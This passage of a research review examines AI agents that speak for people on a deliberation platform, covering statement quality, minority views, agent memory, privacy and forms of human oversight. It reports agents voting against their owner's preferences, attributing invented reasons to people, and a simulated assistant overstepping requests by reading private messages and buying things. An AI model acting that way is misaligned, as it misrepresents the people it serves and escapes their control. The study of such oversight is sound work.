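|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One model, "be specific" | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model, "strongest position" | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Live platform, Schulze | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Live platform, Bradley–Terry | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
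| Central model writes distinct policies | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Central model writes strong positions | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Agents' own concerns, Bradley–Terry | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Agents' own concerns, most acceptable | 0.23 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Agents' own concerns, most disagreeable | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Both judges scored Habermolt's deployed method highest on representativeness. Replacing its voting rule, Schulze, with Bradley–Terry lowered the score by only 0.05 on average, a difference that could easily be chance with ten deliberations. The voting rule can still matter a great deal in a close contest.

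Low and colleagues had expected their platform to do worse because its agents have an incentive to write statements that will win. They conclude from the results that letting the same agents write and rank is not a handicap. But the methods differed in their instructions as well as in who wrote the statements. Habermolt's agents had to look for common ground. The central model had to write statements that would each appeal to a different coalition, and the agents writing from their own person's concerns had to avoid "bland common ground". It isn't surprising that statements written under those last two instructions won less support. The experiment didn't include the obvious comparison, in which a central model writes several common-ground statements for the agents to rank, roughly as the Habermas Machine does.

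### How much support a specific statement loses

Low and colleagues also conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off. A statement that names an actor, a mechanism or a deadline gives people more to object to, so a designer has to choose how much of one to give up for the other. An invented policy illustrates the levels of actionability.

| Level | The policy at that level |
|---|---|
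| 1 | Children's wellbeing must come before the profits of social media companies. |
| 3 | Social media companies should check ages and get a parent's consent before anyone under 15 opens an account. |
| 5 | From 1 September 2027, a social media company with over a million users may not open an account for anyone under 15 unless a parent consents through the national identity service. The communications regulator will audit each company every year and may fine it up to 4% of its revenue. |

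A level 2 statement gives only a direction, such as "children's access to social media should be controlled". At level 3, somebody still has to settle the deadline and the penalty. A level 4 statement names an actor, an action and at least one binding detail. The live platform's winning statements averaged 2.2 with one judge and 1.5 with the other, so a council would typically receive a direction and have to work out the policy itself.

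The extra detail could lose support. Ines might accept the level 3 text but reject the level 5 one because she doesn't want the state's identity service involved in her son's social life. Human experts have the same difficulty. In a Delphi study, a panel answers questionnaires over several rounds to reach agreement. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that the answers can drift towards general statements that leave out the experts' caveats and minority insights.

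The ten-method comparison is weak evidence for how large this effect is, because the two judges' results differ on whether being specific reduces support compared with the baseline. The "be specific" statement lost to the baseline for 74% of the agents counted when GPT was the judge, but beat it for 87% when Claude was. Compared with the live platform's method, being specific lowers support by 0.36 with GPT as the judge and by only 0.06 with Claude, while raising actionability by 1.7 and 1.4 levels respectively. If Claude's judgments are right, most designers should readily accept that trade-off.

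Among the other nine methods, the more representative ones tended to be slightly more actionable, according to both judges. No method in the table came first on both measures, but that doesn't establish that one quality has to fall as the other rises.

No human rated the statements, and LLM judges are a poor substitute. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 4,500 Americans rate AI summaries of public opinion and asked LLMs to rate the same summaries from those people's points of view. The correlation between their ratings never exceeded 0.4. Each item had only one human rater, whose inconsistency would lower the correlation, and Low and colleagues used newer judges. Even so, a gap of 0.06 between two methods could disappear or reverse if the people represented rated the statements themselves.

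The scores also measure preference over a baseline, not acceptance. A statement could beat the baseline for every agent even if nobody would sign either one. A more useful test would show people the same policy at several levels of detail and ask at which level they stop supporting it.

### Rewriting the winner

Low and colleagues suggest getting both qualities by having a model make the winning statement more specific. The new statement would be more actionable, but nobody would have endorsed it, because the agents ranked the original. People are also most likely to dispute the details the model added.

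The invented level 5 text adds five details to the level 3 text: a start date, a size threshold, the identity service, the audits and the fine. If nine in ten supporters of the level 3 text accept each detail and their objections are unrelated, only 59% of them accept all five (0.9⁵). Real objections would overlap, so the loss would probably be smaller, but a platform that still reported the support measured for the level 3 text would mislead the council.

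The platform therefore has to measure support again after a rewrite. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching tool that does this with predictions. The tool draws on voice interviews with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and hiring domestic workers before foreign ones. Users draft a policy, and GPT-4.1 reads each transcript and predicts that person's support on a scale from 0 to 100. When a user changes the text, the model predicts everyone's support again and selects new clips of the interviewees explaining their reasons.

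The model correctly predicted the interviewees' stated positions on the two original policies 82% of the time. The researchers did not ask the interviewees about the revised texts, where prediction errors matter most. They scored the quality of users' statements separately from predicted support, on measures such as how specific a statement was and whether it acknowledged other views. A platform should do the same, because scoring only support favors vague statements.

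Predictions like these could help an agent discard hopeless drafts before the final vote. The simplest way to run that vote is to have every agent rank the rewritten statement alongside the original. Including several rewrites with different details would be better still, so that the model doing the rewriting doesn't settle those details alone. When a decision has real consequences, people should confirm the final text themselves, as they do with the Habermas Machine.

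Habermolt could also avoid the rewrite by asking for detail earlier. It already instructs agents to write statements that are "specific and actionable", but its ranking instructions equate actionability with taking a clear position. "Children's wellbeing must come first" takes a clear position but doesn't specify any action. The "be specific" instructions, which require a named actor and a deadline, produced far more actionable texts from the same opinions. If Habermolt gave those instructions to the agents that write and rank statements, the agents' endorsement would cover the details. Low and colleagues did not test this combination, although it seems the most promising one.

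### Minority views in AI summaries

A statement can also leave out some views as it gains support. Beth Simone Noveck argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that whoever condenses thousands of comments decides what an institution learns from them, so a summary isn't neutral just because a machine wrote it.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* measured what is lost when AI models summarise people's opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, on topics such as tipping and refugee policy, and had 18 models summarise them. Ordinary LLM judges agreed poorly with human ratings of the summaries, so the researchers trained a small scoring model on those ratings. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, which is better than the ordinary judges achieved but still moderate.

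The researchers gathered another 1,000 opinions on each of two of the questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well than other respondents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for the question about tariffs and about 0.02 for the one about how AI had changed people's lives.

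The researchers then used software to pick out unusual opinions from the text alone. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored 0.036 lower on average than the rest, compared with a difference of only 0.001 when the researchers picked opinions at random. The best and worst of the 18 models were 0.07 apart in overall quality, so the loss is small but not trivial, and switching to a better model won't remove it.

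The people who placed themselves in the minority and those the software placed there overlapped by less than 10%. People who felt alone in their view often wrote hesitantly but said fairly common things. People with unusual arguments, such as one who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race, often didn't realise how unusual they were. A platform that only asks people whether they feel unrepresented will miss those with unusual arguments, and one that only searches for unusual text will miss those who feel alone.

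Part of the gap is unavoidable, since a short summary must give fewer words to rare views. Part may come from the scoring model, which could mark down hesitant or odd opinions whatever the summary contains. The random comparison doesn't rule that out. But the finding is consistent with Jarrett and colleagues' experiment, where a weak model's critique left out the wealth-tax supporter's one reservation. A second round of compression would make such losses worse. On Habermolt, the agent first reduces Ines's views to a few sentences, and another agent then reduces hundreds of such opinions to one to three sentences.

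Giving the models more opinions improved the summaries up to about 100, after which their quality levelled off. The abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* on Stanford's website reports a bias from the order in which the model reads the opinions, but the fuller analysis found no consistent effect.

### Agents for Swiss lawmakers

Feedback from the people a statement is meant to represent might protect minority views better than a single summary. Gudiño-Rosero tested this in his thesis with agents representing 138 members of the Swiss parliament from six parties. Each agent drew on a structured record of its lawmaker's votes, speeches and other documents from 2003 to 2023. The agents discussed 12 proposals that Swiss voters decided between 2024 and 2026, and each had to keep to the position its lawmaker had taken in parliament.

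Within each party, a central mediator read the agents' positions and wrote four candidate statements of at most 200 tokens (about 150 words). Every agent reported what each statement got right, left out or distorted, and summed up its agreement in a sentence that software converted into a rating from 1 to 5. The mediator adopted the statement with the highest average rating and used the feedback to write four more, for a total of five rounds. Support should be measured again after a rewrite, and this process did so for every new statement.

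Gudiño-Rosero grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by their earlier votes. A statement covers a faction if the agents of that faction's members rate the statement at least 3.75 on average. Coverage is the share of factions covered, which deliberately gives a small faction the same weight as a large one. For example, if a party has factions of 5, 4, 2 and 2 lawmakers, a statement that covers only the two largest has a coverage of 0.5, although those factions contain 9 of the 13 lawmakers.

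He compared the mediator's statements with each party's press release on the same proposal, and the same agents rated both. The table shows on how many proposals the mediator's coverage was clearly higher. It also shows the results when the ratings were based on the lawmakers' speeches on the proposals instead of their past records, and how closely the two kinds of rating agreed.

| Party | Better coverage, past records | Better coverage, speeches | Correlation between ratings |
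|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | – |

Overall, the mediator did better in 47 of 62 cases, but it had received four rounds of feedback from the agents that scored it, while the press officers had received none. Press releases are also meant to persuade voters and show a united front, not to cover every faction. The low correlations for The Centre and the Swiss People's Party suggest that their agents did not predict those lawmakers' views on the proposals well.

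In one example, the mediator's statement covered more concerns than the party's own press release, but in less detail. The Centre's press release opposed a climate fund because it would cost up to 9.5 billion francs a year, on top of about 2 billion that the government already spends on climate and energy. The mediator's version also opposed the fund and added worries about duplicated funding, pressure on the cantons and centralisation. However, it gave no figures and referred only to "substantial, long-term commitments".

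The experiment also tested a variant without a mediator, in which every lawmaker's agent wrote a candidate statement and the one with the highest average rating won. This is closer to Habermolt's design. Coverage was lower for all three parties in which Gudiño-Rosero tried it. Adding a separate mediator for each faction, whose statements then went to the central mediator, helped the Greens and The Centre but not the others. These results and the missing comparison in Low and colleagues' experiment are good reasons to test a central writer on Habermolt. The agents could still choose the final statement, and the platform would have to publish the writer's instructions, because whoever controls those instructions influences every statement.

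### Protecting minorities when choosing

Good drafting won't help a minority if the voting rule can ignore it. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that the Schulze method is the wrong choice for finding common ground because even a slight majority can override everyone else. They propose a proportional veto. A group can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, where

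share needed > 1 − (size of the group / number of participants).

In the earlier example, 60 people prefer any ban to no ban and 40 prefer the reverse. Suppose the pool contains six versions of a ban and four statements against one. The 40 can block a statement if they all prefer more than 60% of the pool to it, which here means at least seven of the ten statements. If they agree on which three bans are the worst, they can block those three. The 60 can block a statement if they all prefer at least five others to it, and they prefer all six bans to each statement against a ban, so they can block all four of those. The winner must then be one of the three bans the opponents mind least.

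In simulations with preferences written by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of this standard. Common-ground statements written by an LLM usually did well, unless the model was poorly matched to the population. Nobody has tried the veto with real participants.

The veto would also need protection if any agent can add statements. Supporters of a ban could add several extreme versions, and opponents would use up their veto on those. Chooi and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on drawing the statements from a source participants consider broadly fair. This is another argument for central drafting.

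### Reporting disagreement as the result

High coverage and a minority veto can both produce a text that everyone tolerates but that may hide what people still disagree about. Gudiño-Rosero recognises that his own measure has this problem, since combining every faction's concerns in a single statement makes it harder for voters to see where the party is divided. He suggests that future versions state the party's recommendation and then list the points on which its lawmakers differ.

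*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) treats a failure to agree as a valid result. Its system invents people with a stake in a policy, gives each an ethical outlook, and has them debate. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks. The software links the arguments and objections into a map, and a proposal counts as agreed only if it survives the objections. If none does, the system reports the competing positions and evaluates each under several sets of values, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. *EJAI* (2026), which covers disputes over data centres, uses a simpler format. Two invented characters receive the same evidence, one responds to the other, and a table records where they differ.

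Neither system represents actual people, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating KITA AI's output as a consultation. They don't report testing whether it helps policymakers make better decisions. Its rule for unanswered objections would also need changing for AI-delegated deliberation. KITA AI treats an argument as conceded if nobody answers an objection to it, but on Habermolt an objection might go unanswered only because an agent hasn't run recently.

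The idea of a linked record would transfer well, though. A platform could list the main objections beneath the winning statement, along with how many people share each one and the opinions it came from. If Ines found her reservation missing, she could add it, and the council would see it even if the winning statement stayed the same. The list could also distort people's views, so it should use their own words wherever possible.

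### Which result suits which decision

A single statement makes sense when a group must act together on one text, such as a tenants' committee that has to answer a landlord by Friday and can't send contradictory letters. The agents should rank exact wordings, and the committee should see how many people preferred to reject the offer outright. A single statement also suits a group writing down its shared values, where a low actionability score is not a problem.

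If a council still has to weigh the options and write the policy itself, several statements are more useful than one. A proportional slate, with the level of support for each statement, shows the council which compromises are available and who would oppose them. There is also much less pressure to be vague, because each statement has to satisfy only its own supporters.

A map of disagreement works best at the start, when people may not agree on what the question is. If half the participants are arguing about children's health and half about the power of the state, a ranking of bans will hide that difference. Publishing the map first would show the council that it has two questions to ask, and the agents could then interview people about both before anyone drafts a ban.

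## Records of a live platform on what agents say in a person's absence

On Habermolt, agents rarely interview people about an issue before speaking for them. When Low and colleagues analysed the platform's records in 2026, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. To compare ways of producing an opinion, they used 766 opinions that agents had written from memory without asking anyone, 107 from agents that people ran themselves, and 33 that agents had written after interviewing the person on the topic.

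The platform's records don't include what each person would have written, so they can't be used to check whether an agent represented its person accurately. Low and colleagues instead measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. If agents draw on information about the different people they represent, their opinions on a contested question should vary.

### How similar the opinions are

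To compare two texts, software turns each into a long list of numbers that works like an arrow. The arrows for related texts point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

| How the opinion came about | Average similarity | Standard deviation | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
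| From memory, without asking | 0.745 | 0.117 | 766 |
| From an agent the user runs | 0.747 | 0.095 | 107 |
| After a topic interview | 0.649 | 0.077 | 33 |

In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of the 54 autonomous opinions opened with the words "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of these agents had what Low and colleagues count as a substantial memory, although the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. The openings are similar partly because the instructions ask for a clear claim in the first sentence, and the obvious subject is the topic itself. The 36 opinions may have gone on to disagree, but 54 people writing separately would probably have varied their openings more.

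The averages are harder to interpret. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated questions had a typical similarity of about 0.11, while answers expressing different ideas about the same question scored 0.70 to 0.72. A score of 0.745 may therefore be less alarming than it looks. But the scores may not be comparable, because Low and colleagues don't name the software they used, and different programs give different numbers.

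Such scores are also a poor guide to which side a text is on. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) reports a similarity of 0.9 between "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real". *ArguAgent* (2026), which describes a classroom tool, found the same problem with a widely used OpenAI model. That model could score opinions for and against a ban as nearly identical. The averages therefore reflect subject matter and wording more than positions.

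Low and colleagues argue that differences between users can't by themselves explain the gap of about 0.1 between opinions written with and without an interview, but their data don't rule out that explanation. Users chose whether to be interviewed, so those who were may have cared more about the issue or held more unusual views. They may also have chosen questions that invite more varied answers. The average may also rest on few comparisons, since 33 opinions spread evenly over 11 deliberations would give only 33 pairs.

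Even a solid gap would not show that interviews make agents more faithful. Agents that picked positions at random would produce very diverse opinions without representing anyone, and faithful agents for people who agree would produce similar ones. In a better test, the agent would write one opinion from memory, interview the person, and then write another. The person would pick the one closer to their own view without knowing which came after the interview. Because the person and topic would be the same both times, neither could explain a difference.

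Agents with longer memories wrote slightly less distinctive opinions. Across 772 autonomous opinions, the correlation between the length of an agent's memory and its opinion's similarity to the others was +0.15, so length accounted for only about 2% of the variation. People whose agents have long memories may resemble one another, or those memories may have contained little about the topic. The accuracy tests suggest that relevance matters more than quantity.

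*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) found something similar with 20 invented people, seven models and 100 open-ended questions. A one-sentence description of someone's job produced most of the gain in the range of opinions. Adding age, race and location did not consistently widen the range, and narrowed it for some models. A platform shouldn't treat an agent's long memory as a sign that it is ready to speak for someone.

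### Stock arguments from different models

Opinions from agents that people ran themselves were as similar to one another as those from the platform's own agents. Low and colleagues take this as a sign that language models in general converge, but they only presume that the agents people ran used a wider range of models. Other research gives this interpretation some support.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended questions to 25 models, 50 times each. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their answers compared it to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this work and concluded that much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Some of the effect remained, since the original pairs of answers exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two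 to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But the original study had no human answers for comparison, and many people would also compare time to a river.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, prompted 105 models for single words instead of using similarity scores. When prompted to name a tree, the models output "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 of 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data.

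The closest evidence to what Habermolt's agents do comes from *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which compared essays by models from five companies with essays by contributors to 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

The researchers then gave each model a contributor's main argument, a short biography and a description of their tone, and asked it to write as that person. Among people who had made the same main argument, 41.0% of their own supporting arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% when one model wrote for all of them. The newspaper had invited these contributors, probably with variety in mind, so ordinary users might differ less from one another. A language model also judged which arguments matched. Still, the gap is large, and it appeared even though the models had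 been given each person's main argument.

The models also tended to give general reasons, while people cited particular cases. If Ines's agent has been told only that she supports a ban, it will probably write that social media harms children's mental health, whereas she might have said that her son is awake at midnight answering a group chat. Both reasons support the ban, but the group would learn something new only from hers.

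*DOCKET* (2026) found the same pattern in comments on proposed US regulations. Giving a model a persona changed its stance much more than it changed which of the real commenters' arguments it made. Between 55% and 63% of the models' claims addressed a topic the commenters had raised but made a point none of them had made.

Models differ more in their default positions. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models draft texts on 107 Swedish election issues. GPT was mostly neutral on 77, while Grok consistently backed the proposal on 50 and DeepSeek on 38. However, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites several studies in which most models leaned the same way, including one that found over 75% agreement with left-wing parties on a German voting questionnaire. Mixing models would probably vary agents' default stances more than their reasons. *The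 Deliberative Deficit* (2026) also argues that agents that reach agreement may have held similar positions from the start.

Telling agents to be more original would be a mistake. When Kim and colleagues asked models for essays that were as varied as possible, only 48% to 60% of the main arguments matched anything a human contributor had said. On Habermolt, agents given that instruction would improve the similarity scores by attributing more invented reasons to people, so it would be better to collect people's real reasons.

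### What the agent asks and what it saves

Low and colleagues identify four design decisions that affect an agent's opinion: how it interviews the person, what it saves to memory, how it turns that memory into an opinion, and when it joins a deliberation unasked. Their data can't separate the effects of these decisions, but Habermolt's prompts show what its designers chose.

The agent uses the same prompt for casual chats and topic interviews. The prompt instructs the agent to match the user's energy and tone and to keep messages to one to three sentences. This should make chats pleasant, but the published guidelines don't warn against leading questions, even though Low and Duys recognise that framing can push the same parent towards or away from a ban.

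Research interviewers get stricter instructions. For *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), a polling expert designed the interview, and the chatbot had to ask open questions, acknowledge answers without judging them and avoid suggesting possible answers. The interviewer in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) asked ten questions on fixed subjects, then three to five follow-ups that quoted the person's words and asked about anything unclear or inconsistent. According to that paper's subtitle, interviews reveal "traits, not decision policies", so even a careful interview may not show an agent which compromise someone would choose.

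The evidence on improvised follow-up questions is mixed. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) cites one study in which GPT-4's questions drew out less detail than questions written beforehand, and two that found AI-generated questions could add depth. A sensible compromise would be to ask everyone the same few fixed questions on each topic, then improvise the rest. Everyone discussing the social media ban would then have to consider both children's health and the role of the state. Whoever writes the fixed questions gains influence over the result, so the platform should publish them.

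Like Habermolt's agents, ChatGPT chooses what to save in its memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 users who had donated their data. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without an explicit request, and 84% were directly grounded in what the user had written. If Habermolt's agents had the same rate of grounding, a memory with 50 entries would contain eight without a direct basis, and any of them could affect every later opinion.

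The prompt for autonomous participation carries a bigger risk. It tells the agent to process the person's corrections, join deliberations, and then save anything new about the person's values. The corrections are a good source for this, but if there aren't any, much of what the agent has just read was written by itself or other agents. Anything it infers about the person from that text is a guess, so agents should save only what the person has said or approved.

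Some entries also affect the agent's answers far more than others. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models adapt their answers strongly to a stated political preference. On a 0-to-1 scale of explained variation, political preference scored between 0.12 and 0.37, depending on the model, and no other attribute scored above 0.02. One line about which party Ines votes for could therefore outweigh several lines about her actual views. Without party labels, the agent would have less information to use on unfamiliar topics, but it ought to ask her about those anyway.

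### How much doubt an agent can express

Habermolt's ban on hedging in opinions responds to a real problem. Kim and colleagues found that, on questions with two clear sides, 63% of the models' essays took a strong stance, compared with 76% of the human essays. But about a quarter of the human essays did not take a strong stance, even though people wrote them for a debate. When Habermolt's users corrected their agents, some wanted the kind of qualification that the prompt forbids.

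The prompt allows the agent only to make a one-sided claim or to write "I don't have a clear position on this". The second answer is right for an agent that has never discussed the issue with Ines, but wrong for one that knows she is torn. The prompt should also allow an opinion that gives both of her concerns and what would settle the matter for her, as long as all of this is in her memory. The agent could then express Ines's own ambivalence, and the prompt would still stop the model from adding balance out of habit.

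Low and colleagues don't report how often agents said they had no clear position. A platform should count this, because if agents with two-sentence memories almost never say it, the instruction to do so isn't working.

The admission also has no effect on the vote. An agent can admit that it doesn't know what Ines thinks and still submit a full ranking in her name, which helps choose the winner. The platform could easily give the admission an effect by leaving that ranking out of the count.

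It would be even better if the agent stayed out. Low and Duys want agents that can distinguish between having a real basis for speaking and guessing. A platform could check for this ability in several ways before letting an agent join.

- The agent has to cite something the person said about the issue.
- It writes the opinion again with an empty memory. If the opinion stays the same, the memory probably contributed nothing.
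- It answers a reworded version of the question. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on some topics, several models changed their stance when the wording changed.

These checks are untested for this purpose, and they will sometimes stop an agent that is right. For example, Ines may hold the view the model would have produced anyway, and the agent could confirm this by asking her a single question.

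Strict rules would also make deliberations smaller and tilt them towards people who talk to their agents a lot. For an informal discussion, a platform could publish guesses, label them clearly and leave them out of the count. If a council is going to act on the result, the agent should have to ask the person first.

### Free text or separate entries

If Habermolt replaced its single block of text with the separate, traceable entries that Low and colleagues now favour, and added dates and quotations, part of Ines's memory might look like this:

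| Date | Entry | Her words | Opinions it shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Thinks social media is harming her son | "He's up at midnight answering a group chat" | Social media ban, school phones |
| 2 March | Wants ministers to stay out of family life | "That's for parents to sort out" | None |
| 9 May | Would accept a ban if parents could opt out | "Fine, if I get the final say" | Social media ban |

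The "None" in the second row would show her at once that her agent had ignored half her view. If she corrected the first entry, the platform could list the two opinions that might need to change. The dates would help the agent notice that her view had developed since March, and the quotations would let it give her reasons instead of stock ones.

Tracing an entry back to its source is already practical. ChatGPT's records link each memory to the message that prompted it, which let Dash and colleagues check the memories. It is harder to determine which entries shaped an opinion, because an agent's list of the entries it used may not match what influenced the text. The platform could test an important entry by removing it and having the agent write the opinion again.

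Separate entries can also lose the connections between a person's views. If the software retrieves only the entry about Ines's son, her agent will support the ban without reservation. One block of text avoids this and is easier to read through. A platform could get most of the benefits of both by storing entries separately but giving the agent all of them whenever it writes, at least until the memory becomes very long.

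### Who runs the agent and who holds the memory

The agents that people run themselves use OpenClaw, free software for running a personal AI agent on the user's own device. According to the online guide *OpenClaw*, the software stores conversations and memories on the device as plain text files. The user can therefore move the memory to another service, and also chooses the model and prompts. Habermolt makes most of these choices for the platform's own agents.

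That freedom makes opinions harder to compare. If two agents share a model and prompts, a difference between their opinions is more likely to come from the people they represent. With user-run agents, the difference may come from the software, and the platform can't tell whether an interview took place. Habermolt's weekly check for misrepresentation compares an agent's actions with its stored memory, but the platform holds no memory for OpenClaw agents. It could instead ask owners and their agents the same ten questions and compare the answers. This would catch unintentional misrepresentation, although a dishonest owner could cheat.

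Running the agent at home gives less privacy than it seems to. Unless the model also runs on the user's device, the company hosting the model receives whatever parts of the memory the agent includes in a request. Either way, the agent sends its finished opinion to the platform, where other agents read it.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts data revealing political opinions in a special category, along with data about health and religion. Organisations may process such data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Dash and colleagues found special-category data in 7% of ChatGPT's memory entries. The share would be far higher on a deliberation platform, because its purpose is to record political opinions.

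General acceptance of terms at sign-up is therefore unlikely to be enough. The platform would need to explain what it stores, who can read it and which companies' models process it. Low and colleagues run Habermolt as a public research experiment, so its users also need to know that their data may be used in a paper. People can demand a copy of their data and, in many cases, its correction or deletion. Storing each view as a separate entry would make consent and deletion easier to manage, since a person could agree to keep one view and delete another.

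Memories can contain information about people who never signed up. If Ines tells her agent that her thirteen-year-old son has been treated for anxiety, the platform holds his health data. The agent should leave that out of the memory, or at least out of anything it publishes. Deleting the entry later won't remove the detail from statements that other agents wrote after reading it.

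## Records of how people check and correct their agents

The right to see and correct what an agent has stored helps only the people who use it. Low and Duys designed revision as an afterthought, then came to see it as the part of Habermolt they should care about most. They found that getting people to come back is at least as hard as representing them or combining their views. How often people need to come back depends on how the platform supervises its agents.

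### Five ways to supervise an agent

Suppose Ines's agent takes 20 actions a week, such as filing an opinion or ranking a set of statements, and she needs a minute to check each one. The table uses invented times to show roughly how long she would spend on each of five forms of oversight.

| Form of oversight | How it works | Ines's effort | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Nothing goes out until she agrees | 20 minutes a week | Until she replies |
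| Delay with a veto | Each draft waits 48 hours, then goes out unless she stops it | Up to 20 minutes a week | Two days for every action |
| Correction afterwards | The agent acts at once, and she can change the action later | Up to 20 minutes a week | None |
| Alerts for risky actions | The agent waits for her only when the platform flags an action, perhaps three times a week | 3 minutes a week | Only for flagged actions |
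| Renewal of the mandate | Every three months she reviews the memory and some recent opinions, and the agent stops if she doesn't | 15 minutes every three months | None until the mandate lapses |

Approval and a veto give Ines the same drafts to read, but they differ in what happens when she doesn't respond. If she goes on holiday for two weeks, her agent says nothing under an approval rule, but under a veto it takes 40 actions she has never seen. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) describes a similar range in research on automation, from systems that suggest an action, through those that act unless a human vetoes it, to those that act and then inform the human. The closer a platform is to acting first and informing people afterward, the more people it represents who are busy, and the more mistakes it lets through.

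A delay is useful because agents act quickly. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a simulated legislature at Stanford where, a few minutes in, one student's agent was voting against its owner's preferences on every issue.

Correcting an action afterwards doesn't always undo its effects. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after an irreversible action, the person is notified but has no control. Ines can rewrite an opinion at any time, but another agent may already have built a statement on it, and a council may have acted on the result.

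Alerts work only if someone or something notices the danger in time. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) gives an example from Indexed Finance, an online organisation whose members vote on how to use its funds. The organisation nearly lost money because so few members were voting on a proposal. A prominent member raised the alarm while voting was still open, and many people voted against the proposal at the last minute.

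Renewal has a partial precedent in Cardano, a blockchain whose users can delegate their votes to representatives. According to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a representative who hasn't voted for about 100 days becomes inactive, and the votes delegated to them stop counting towards voting thresholds. This rule deals with representatives who lose interest, but an AI agent will keep voting for years, so a deliberation platform needs a rule for when the represented person does.

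A platform can combine these forms, for example by letting people correct informal opinions afterwards but asking them to first approve a ranking that will help decide a budget. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing it once an agent has proved reliable. The last part is hard to apply here because an agent whose owner has never checked it will have no recorded mistakes, even if it has made many.

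### What people do with approval requests

Most of the evidence on approval comes from coding agents, which ask programmers for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

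An automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects. Willison (2026), a software and AI blogger, agrees that people tire of constant requests but notes that the check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of programmers in which 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The paper warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the person may only have been tired or in a hurry. On a deliberation platform, 30 approvals in a row would therefore be weak grounds for letting an agent act alone.

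People seem to engage more when they review a whole plan than when they review a single step. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This suggests asking Ines to approve her position on the social media ban once, before her agent writes anything, instead of sending her each opinion and ranking that follows from it.

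Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who have used it for 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users go from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to watch for trouble instead of checking every step. On complex tasks, the agent stops to ask a question more often than its user interrupts it.

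Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the assistant's user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another saw only the actions that a model had flagged. The third set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four categories of action, such as spending money.

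| Form of oversight | Requests per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Approve flagged actions | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
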